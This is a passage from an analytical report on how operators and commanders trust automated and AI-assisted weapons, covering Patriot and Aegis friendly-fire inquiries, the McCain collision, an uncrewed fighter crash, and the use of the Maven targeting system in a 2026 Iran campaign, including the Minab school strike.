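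In September Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, told a panel on counter-drone defence that people should be in the loop at first and eventually outside it. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, quotes him as saying that trust is crucial when an operator has only seconds to act and must save scarce interceptors. Hiatt has a commercial interest in this view, but his point about time is sound, because an operator who needs a minute to overcome doubts about a system cannot use it against a drone that arrives in ten seconds.

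Raising operators' trust in AI helps only if they trust it too little. The Israeli results suggest that some soldiers do, while Holbrook's results suggest that some people trust it far too much. Kendall's simulations could correct either error if they showed pilots the software failing as often, and in the same ways, as it does in the air. A simulation in which the uncrewed jet always performs well would raise trust whether or not the jet was reliable, and the first real failure might then destroy that trust.

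### The operator's question and the commander's

An operator has to judge whether the system's output is right. A commander with ten batteries has broader doubts about how the crews and their machines will behave together when no senior officer is watching, and about who will be held responsible for the result. Better displays and more practice may resolve most of the operator's doubts but few of the commander's.

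Part of the commander's uncertainty concerns the operators. Suppose operators across the ten batteries accept 90 per cent of the software's labels. Each crew may be checking every label and rejecting the doubtful 10 per cent, or nine crews may be accepting every label while the other crew rejects them all. In the second case, no crew has calibrated trust, and what happens to an airliner depends on which battery it flies past. *Black Box Warfare* found that trust varied with personal predispositions, the stakes and the information on the screen. A unit's behaviour can therefore change when operators are posted in or out, even if the software stays the same.

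Commanders can make crews more uniform by telling them when to follow the machine. A rule based on a known weakness of the machine, such as an order to handle low-flying helicopters by hand, reduces both kinds of uncertainty. A general order to trust the system makes the unit easier to predict but stops operators from using evidence that the machine lacks. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures demand more trust than a system's accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. They think that early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an AI targeting system, were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Experiments on individual operators cannot detect whether procedures demand too much trust, because commanders set the procedures beforehand.

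The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns that soldiers and commanders may unconsciously shift accountability to a system that sounds authoritative. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes the related fear that people who can blame a machine will take less care to prevent mistakes. Both concerns are plausible, but neither has much experimental support so far. Holbrook's participants yielded to the robot more often when they rated it as intelligent, which suggests that they were deferring to its supposed competence at least as much as to its authority. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose raising the stakes in future experiments to see whether participants use the AI to spread the blame.

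In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Carroll asks whether commanders can remain accountable for decisions whose logic they cannot see. They already answer for subordinates whose reasoning they cannot see, but they chose how to train those subordinates and can relieve them of duty. They may have had no say in how software was trained and no way to correct its faults. Commanders may also worry through an inquiry months later, whereas operators stop worrying once they learn whether a track was hostile or friendly.

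At the highest levels of command, the two roles merge. An essay in War on the Rocks describes commanders who would carry out an advanced AI's strategies without fully understanding its reasoning, and argues that more creative systems are harder to understand. Like an operator, such a general doubts whether the plan is right, but usually cannot check it against a picture or a second sensor and must also answer for it.

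### From students and simulators to combat

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. Israeli soldiers approved fewer strikes when the recommendation came from software, and since chance decided who saw which version, the source of the recommendation must have caused the difference. Experiments on civilians can reveal such effects too. Holbrook's experiments with students and online volunteers are adequate evidence that people easily defer to a confident partner when they have only an uncertain memory to go on, and military training does not obviously improve memory of an image seen for two-thirds of a second.

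Training, fatigue, fear and familiarity with the equipment could all change these percentages, in directions that are hard to guess. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis behind the West Point study was that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty outputs. The cadets had to identify aircraft in seven or ten seconds, but they were answering a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and the comparison group had the same time limits. The study therefore provides some evidence about cadets, but almost none about how people would behave in battle. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats.

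Serving personnel are a better sample, but the strikes in these experiments are still simulated. Soldiers who know that researchers are recording their choices may be more careful than they would be on the fortieth target of a night shift. The Israeli participants used a faithful copy of a real system, but the experiment could not reproduce the pressure from a commander who wants more targets by morning.

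The proportion of wrong advice may distort the results most. It was about half in the aircraft, drone and Australian experiments, and no armed force would knowingly field a system that bad. Operators who see many mistakes stay alert, but those who see only two in 100 tracks may have stopped checking before the second. Patriot crews' unwarranted trust in their automation suggests as much. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how often operators would reject a good system's advice and understate how often they would follow its rare errors.

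Researchers use so much wrong advice because their sessions are short. At an error rate of 2 per cent, an operator would see about 20 mistakes in 1,000 tracks, and the cadets' whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. An armed force that tests crews and software together before fielding can spread the 1,000 tracks over several weeks of ordinary shifts, then count how many of the mistakes each crew catches and how many correct labels it rejects.

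## Accident investigations of automated weapons, ships and aircraft

Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war used an automated system that was usually right, but a wrong decision to fire or to hold fire could kill people. No experiment on trust in AI has reproduced those conditions. Investigators later reconstructed what the crews saw, what they believed and what nobody had told them, and others have done the same for accidents at sea and in flight tests. These investigations show in detail how automation surprises the people who use it. No published investigation attributes any of these accidents to a learned model, so the findings apply to newer AI systems only by analogy.

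### Patriot's automatic mode

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks targets, and a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

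Safeguard's owners would have accepted a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot covers a lower and busier part of the sky, where many tracks are ambiguous. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they could not handle unusual situations reliably. Engineers had moved hand-written rules into conditions they weren't designed for, so distribution shift can affect hand-written rules as well as learned models.

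When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to take part in each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, although critics dispute how many missiles it hit, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then shortened crews' training and put less experienced people at the controls. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

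### A jet that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning to their base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. As the jet began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, it appeared on the screen of the battery, which was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The computer compared the track with its stored criteria and displayed the symbol for a radar-homing anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queried the jet and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

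The board listed eight contributory factors. One was that the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of who was flying where. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means a battery working on its own, not automatic fire.)

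The board believed that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, and that a delay probably would have too, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed. Sources disagree on whether the crew had time to wait. The board says the crew had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, for example one from the track's first appearance and the other from its classification. A minute would have let the crew watch the track for a while before firing, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the computer's classification.

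It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If the Tornado shootdown was one of these, that person had little information except the machine's label and the missing IFF reply. The software at fault was conventional, and an engineer could read its criteria and narrow them. Training was also at fault because it had taught crews to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

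*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American inquiry's simpler explanation. US Central Command said that Patriot misidentified the aircraft because its IFF transponder had failed, and that the crew had followed existing procedures. This is consistent with the British findings but omits the broad criteria, without which Patriot would not have mistaken a jet with a silent transponder for a missile.

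### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the control system could not fire even though it stayed in automatic mode.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired at the false track. The interceptor, Patriot's newest type, uses its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

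The temporary safeguard had changed the meaning of the order "ready." The word normally describes a state of preparation, but with the batteries in automatic mode, the order had become the last human decision before a launch. To predict the result, the director had to remember the settings of two separate controls, neither of which was dangerous alone. Radar interference and conventional software created the false track, but the procedure and the design of the modes made it lethal. Hawley complains that automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. A command post display that linked the two settings, for instance by warning that a ready launcher would fire, might have prevented the launch.

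An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not ended the engagement after the missile left the launcher. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

### What the crews believed and what others knew

In his 2007 report, Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews thought that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. A series of operational tests had shown that it misclassified tracks, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem in later software, and training and procedures did not account for it. In Holland Michel's terms, the failure was technically predictable but not operationally predictable, because somebody in the Army could have foreseen it but the people in the control van could not.

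This was closer to the patterned errors of engagement mode A than to the scattered errors of mode B. If the crews had known that jets descending towards a friendly airfield could resemble anti-radiation missiles, they could have been more suspicious of that label near coalition bases. An official inquiry found that their training instead emphasised "rote drills". Hawley argues that such drills also give crews false confidence, because a crew that performs them well believes it is ready for combat.

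Some pilots anticipated the danger from Patriots better than the Patriot crews did. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. On 25 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, without hurting anyone. One pilot said that Patriots had been locking on to friendly aircraft "on a regular basis". Aircrews recognised these unwanted locks as warnings about the system, while the Patriot crews saw only tracks on a screen. A force that wants to know when its classifier fails should therefore ask the friendly crews who might be targeted by mistake.

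After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later changed the software, the chain of command for engagements and the training. Hawley reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of the new software. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

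Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the later inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley has some interest in that verdict because his warnings went unheeded, but the British board and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board also criticised training and excessive reliance on the machine. Hawley himself writes that human factors specialists can say very well what kinds of error a design will cause, but hardly at all how many there will be or when. Such a forecast is useful to a trainer but much less so to a commander who has to decide tonight whether to switch to automatic.

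### Aegis and the Navy's caution

The US Navy's Aegis combat system tracks, identifies and engages aircraft and missiles, and like Patriot, it can fire without human action. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems function by function and find them very similar, but the Army and Navy use them differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors check the identity of a track, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic mode. The ship can also automate identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, identification and the removal of false tracks separately. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning.

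The contrast is only partial. Under the same manual, a crew that is short of time and gets no correct IFF reply must assume that the contact is an enemy. A crew following that rule could have shot down the Tornado too. A cruiser also has room for a large team, while two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements. The Army later tested a larger command post modelled on the ones in Aegis cruisers, which suggests that it saw staffing as part of the problem.

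On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data showing the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

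Congress and the Navy attributed the error to "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit the event they expect. Later researchers have paid more attention to the displays. Aegis showed altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to calculate the rate during a battle from readings taken at different times. Crew members may also have mistaken falling range for falling altitude. Captain Kristen Dotterway reconstructed another possibility, in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's data.

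Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes disaster as an example of harm from bias against automation. That seems doubtful, because the crew misread the display rather than rejecting what it showed. The interface and the crew's expectations better explain the evidence, and no account attributes the disaster to poor radar data. Whatever the cause, one disaster under each service's approach is not enough to show which approach is safer.

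### Thirty-six years later

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The cruiser was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman during a Houthi counter-attack, a few hours after the carrier's first strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook the F/A-18, which was returning to the carrier, for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18 a minute later, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

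The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the cruise. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. But the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working, and they thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Tornado's crew had not known their transponder was not working either. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should make their failures obvious would have helped in both cases, because a missing reply means "possible enemy" only if the equipment works.

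Word of the mistake was also slow to reach anyone who could stop it. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw friendly tracks where others had reported a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The Navy found fault with both the software and the people. Officials said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown. The investigators still held the captain responsible for a decision that was wrong given all the information he had. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) stresses the lack of joint training between the cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier group. The ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the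 group.

### New controls for an old task

The accident involving the destroyer USS John S. McCain is directly relevant to replacing human-operated equipment because the Navy had replaced the ship's familiar controls with a touch screen. The ship had no computer that chose targets or steered it into danger by itself, and its rudder and propellers worked as before. A ship can therefore become less predictable to its crew without any change in what it can do.

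Early on 21 August 2017, the McCain was heading for Singapore through one of the world's busiest straits. Its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, asked for two people to share the helm. As they divided the controls, they accidentally transferred steering to another station. The ship was in a backup mode that "allowed for an unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control," according to investigators quoted by Professional Mariner. The helmsman thought the steering had failed. While the crew tried to regain control, amid some confusion over which station controlled which propeller, the ship turned left across the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

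The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* gives the probable cause in its title. PassageMaker reprints the investigators' separate findings, including that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely and that the bridge's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The interface and the training failed together, since a crew can manage even a confusing screen if they have practised on it. The crew were also badly short of sleep.

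Sanchez had habitually used the backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. He did so partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions, and two other captains had advised it. Patriot commanders had done something similar when they put launchers on standby. In both cases, people worked around a normal operating mode they distrusted, and created a combination of settings whose behaviour they could not predict. A force that gives users an automatic mode they distrust should therefore test the workarounds they are likely to adopt.

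After the collision, the Navy asked crews about the system. They overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and the Navy decided to put physical throttles back. In its review of the accident, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering people who were proficient with the older equipment.

### Ding's case against procurement

Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, traces the Vincennes, Patriot and McCain accidents to how the US military bought software. In the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and typical users try it near the end. Ding argues that designers who rarely meet users build confusing displays and miss hazards that users would have pointed out. He adds that when late tests do reveal a hazard, changing the design is too expensive, so the hazard remains.

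Ding illustrates the argument with a 1991 Patriot failure. The longer the system's computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked missiles. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. An Iraqi missile then hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

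Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe about the Vincennes. Jaffe was an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Managers objected that the screen had little room, operators might have too much to read and the radar could not always measure the rate well. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. His account is good evidence that the designers considered the hazard and left it in. But if Dotterway's reconstruction is right, Jaffe's indicator would have correctly shown that the landing Navy aircraft was descending, and the crew would have been just as misled without a warning that the track number had changed.

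Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force and its partners flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which builds programs in short cycles and tests them with users throughout. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team consulted users and fixed it within 12 hours. Kessel Run had replaced a contractor's programme that still had little contact with users ten years after officials set its requirements.

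Ding tests this explanation against the normal-accident and high-reliability theories described earlier. The Patriot evidence gives some support to all three. The loss of the Tornado supports Ding's explanation, because testers had found the misclassification years before and nobody had fixed it. The loss of the F/A-18 looks more like a normal accident, because it required a combination of a false track, a temporary standby rule, a misunderstood order and a seeker that happened to find a jet.

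Ding is least persuasive when he dismisses better crews as a remedy for Patriot. He argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. He cites the British board on the time available, but the board also thought that a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, and that a crew with a fuller picture of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise the jet. Different training might have been enough if the crew had a minute, though Ding is right if it had only ten seconds. The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the McCain collision also gives training and procedures more prominence than design.

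His cases also have a selection problem. The US military used the waterfall method for most of its software in those years, so most accidents would have involved systems built that way even if the method made no difference. If 90 per cent of systems were built with it, the chance that three accidents picked at random would all involve such systems is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. To show that the method causes accidents, Ding would need to know the accident rate of systems built in other ways. Kabul does not provide that rate. It was one operation, as Ding acknowledges, and the worst consequence of a planning error would have been an aircraft forced to land in the wrong place. The planning tool also failed under load. The repair went well, but a missile crew cannot wait 12 hours for one.

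Ding's argument is stronger as an account of what came before the other causes, which is partly how he presents it. Design decisions can make a system so complicated that normal accidents become likely, or so opaque that a careful crew cannot manage it. However, frequent revision means that crews must keep relearning the system. Kessel Run could change its tool mid-operation because the planners worked with the developers and saw the results immediately. An air-defence crew that received new classification rules overnight would need at least a list of which tracks the computer now labelled differently.

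### Drone boats and an uncrewed fighter

In August 2025 Reuters reported two mishaps in the US Navy's tests of autonomous boats. During a demonstration off California that July, one boat stalled, and while officials were working on the software fault, a boat from a rival manufacturer struck its side, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing that boat's captain into the sea. The captain was rescued. A person familiar with the incidents told Reuters that they resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

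That suggests conventional faults at the interface between two companies' products, although an anonymous account is much weaker evidence than an inquiry. Testing each product alone might well have missed such faults. The towing accident also involved a mundane problem. Seafarers know how a boat without power behaves under tow, but they lack long experience of towing boats with a working engine and a computer that can start it.

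The crash of a YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026 has a clearer official explanation. The aircraft, one of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, came down near a California desert airport owned by its manufacturer, General Atomics, and nobody was hurt. The company and the Air Force reviewed the crash and attributed it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. An autopilot needs these values because the same movement of a control surface turns a light aircraft more than a heavy one, and an aircraft whose weight lies too far back is hard to stabilise.

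The autopilot is separate from the mission software, the so-called AI pilot that two other companies are developing to carry out a human's instructions, so the crash should not be counted as a failure of that AI. It is unclear from the published explanation whether the autopilot used wrong data or miscalculated from correct data. The difference matters to users because a ground crew can check the data by weighing the aircraft but can hardly check the calculation.

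General Atomics corrected the software, and the YFQ-42A flew again in May after a six-week pause. Only one aircraft had crashed, but the pause affected every YFQ-42A because they all needed the same correction. A rival aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, kept flying during the pause, with ordinary airmen instead of test pilots running its sorties. Having a second supplier kept the programme going, and the Air Force ordered production in June. Its officials said they had accepted the risk of a crash in testing so that crews would not face it in operations. That is reasonable as long as the tests cover the conditions in which crews will fly.

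### Rates that accident reports cannot supply

US Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements in 2003. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, because he includes the radar's lock on the F-16. With so few cases, chance alone makes either figure very uncertain. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent.

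The choice of denominator matters even more. An engagement rate helps someone decide whether to trust the next launch, but a pilot would rather know the risk per flight. UPI reported that more than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day, or at least 14,000 flights in the two weeks up to White's death. Two losses make that risk about one in 7,000, although nobody has published how many of those flights passed within reach of a Patriot. An engineer would want to know how many friendly tracks the computer classified and how many it got wrong, including every false lock that ended harmlessly. Accident investigators seldom collect those figures because their job is to explain one event.

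Accident investigations also leave out the times when the same behaviour worked. Crews presumably trusted Patriot without question in its nine successful engagements too, and a slower, more doubtful crew might have let some of those missiles through. An inquiry into the two shootdowns shows only the harm that trust did, so commanders cannot use it to decide how much scepticism to teach. Nor can they use it to rank the causes, because the British board's eight factors had to coincide, or nearly so, and one accident does not show how often each factor occurs alone.

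Investigators also choose how far back to trace the causes of an accident. Ding argues that boards of serving officers tend to avoid the design process. The official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never to RCA, which developed the ship's Aegis combat system. Hawley and Ding start from human factors and procurement, and find causes there. The Navy has blacked out many of the Gettysburg investigators' conclusions, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the withheld material would change how responsibility is divided between machine and crew.

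Accidents would be harder to explain if the software were learned. The British board could read the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad, and recommend better rules, training and IFF equipment. If a trained model had misclassified the Tornado, the board could have replayed the track and reproduced the error, but it would not have found a specific rule to correct. Readable rules did not help the Patriot crew that night, however, because nobody had told them how the rules would classify a descending jet.

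Even a perfect explanation of each shootdown would not show whether automatic mode made friendly fire more likely than a crew using semi-automatic mode in the same conditions. If one mode hit a friendly aircraft in 5 per cent of engagements and the other in 10 per cent, a force would need records of about 430 engagements in each mode to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

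## What combat use shows about reliability

Accident investigators study a few failures and seldom learn how often the same equipment worked. A large air campaign involves thousands of uses, enough in principle to measure a system's error rate. The United States fought such a campaign against Iran from 28 February 2026, with AI software central to its targeting. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides have drones that can steer themselves for part of an attack. Most public figures from these wars describe speed and scale, and very few concern mistakes.

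### What Maven did in the Iran campaign

US forces planned their strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system works. Machine-learning models draw a yellow box around each possible target in a satellite or drone picture, and an analyst checks the label. Another program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

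Maven also included Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to CSIS, such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action. Accounts differ on how much Claude did in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, credits Maven as a whole with identifying and prioritising targets, and describes Claude as an additional "reasoning layer". Neither account explains what Claude contributed to any particular target. This matters because proposing a building for attack is a much graver task than summarising a file about it,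 and mistakes in the two tasks would need different remedies.

Maven replaced older equipment as well as labour. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Staff used to move detections from one system to the next by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that was supported by more than 2,000 people. The 2003 staff spent much of their time collecting data, which software does better. But each transfer by hand also gave someone a chance to notice that a target looked wrong, and a smaller staff has fewer such chances.

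### Counting targets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley told a conference covered by Breaking Defense that they hit "13,000 targets in 38 days", an average of about 340 a day, or about a third of the first day's number. By 5 March the total was only a little over 2,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The first day's total partly measures preparation and firepower, because a staff can prepare that day's list long before a war and the number of targets it can strike depends on the aircraft and missiles within range.

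It is also unclear how much Maven increased the tempo. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which US forces carried out without Maven. If they could attack on half that scale in 2003, the tenfold figure cannot refer to the size of an attack, but it may refer to how many targets each analyst can process.

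The totals use different units. Stanley counted targets, while Kane and Chaudhry count strikes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a total of 13,500 strikes, almost all with Maven's support. One target can take several strikes, and strike totals include strikes on the wrong building.

These numbers don't show the error rate. US forces could have attacked 13,000 targets with 130 mistakes, an error rate of 1 per cent, or with 650, a rate of 5 per cent. A tool that made staff ten times as fast and halved their error rate would still lead to five times as many mistakes per day. Growth in use doesn't measure reliability either. Classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next during the campaign, but staff may use a tool heavily because it is accurate, because it is fast or because a war has started.

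The pace of targeting alone doesn't show whether people checked the targets properly, though critics sometimes treat it as evidence that they can't have. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have had almost half an hour for each, and they could have done much of the work before the war. To judge the checking, an outsider would need to know how long people spent on each target and how many they rejected.

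Speed can also protect people. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is better evidence of a benefit than a count of targets, because a pilot who learns of a missile battery sooner can avoid it. The value of faster warnings still depends on how many of them were false.

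One set of accuracy figures for Maven is public. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeats, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to apply to the Iran campaign, and they measure the software's labels before an analyst has checked them. But a commander needs this kind of breakdown by conditions. If a quarter of the pictures were taken in bad conditions, a system that got 30 per cent of those right and 60 per cent right overall would get 70 per cent right in good conditions. A commander who knew this could assign analysts to identify the objects in the cloudy pictures themselves.

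### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

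The US government has confirmed much less. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after early evidence pointed to a US missile (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but by late September the military had not formally accepted responsibility. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October. No official finding establishes that AI contributed to the strike.

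Press reports agree that old information led to the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Bloomberg's sources said military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, which a reviewer could have found by comparing old and current pictures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information.

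The claims about AI come from anonymous sources. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack that day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. If so, the case would be an example of automation bias, but the public has only a summary of what these people said. Early reports that a chatbot had picked the target now look doubtful. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently played no decisive part in the selection.

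Semafor's sources blamed people, while Bloomberg's described a recommendation from Maven. Both may be right, because a program that ranks targets from a database will rank a school as a barracks if the database lists it as one. Testing the recognition models would not have revealed that fault, since the models could have interpreted every picture correctly.

The same entry could have misled a staff without Maven, and people overlooked the analyst's note. The software may have contributed by leaving less time for someone to become suspicious. According to Bloomberg, it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. A planner who spent an afternoon assembling a file on the site might have found the public information about the school, or might have just copied the label. Judging which is more likely would require knowing how often slower staffs caught outdated entries in earlier wars.

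Cuts to civilian-harm review also make the software's effect harder to isolate. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. Because the military gained a faster tool and lost some of its reviewers within a short period, it is impossible to tell from a single strike which mattered more.

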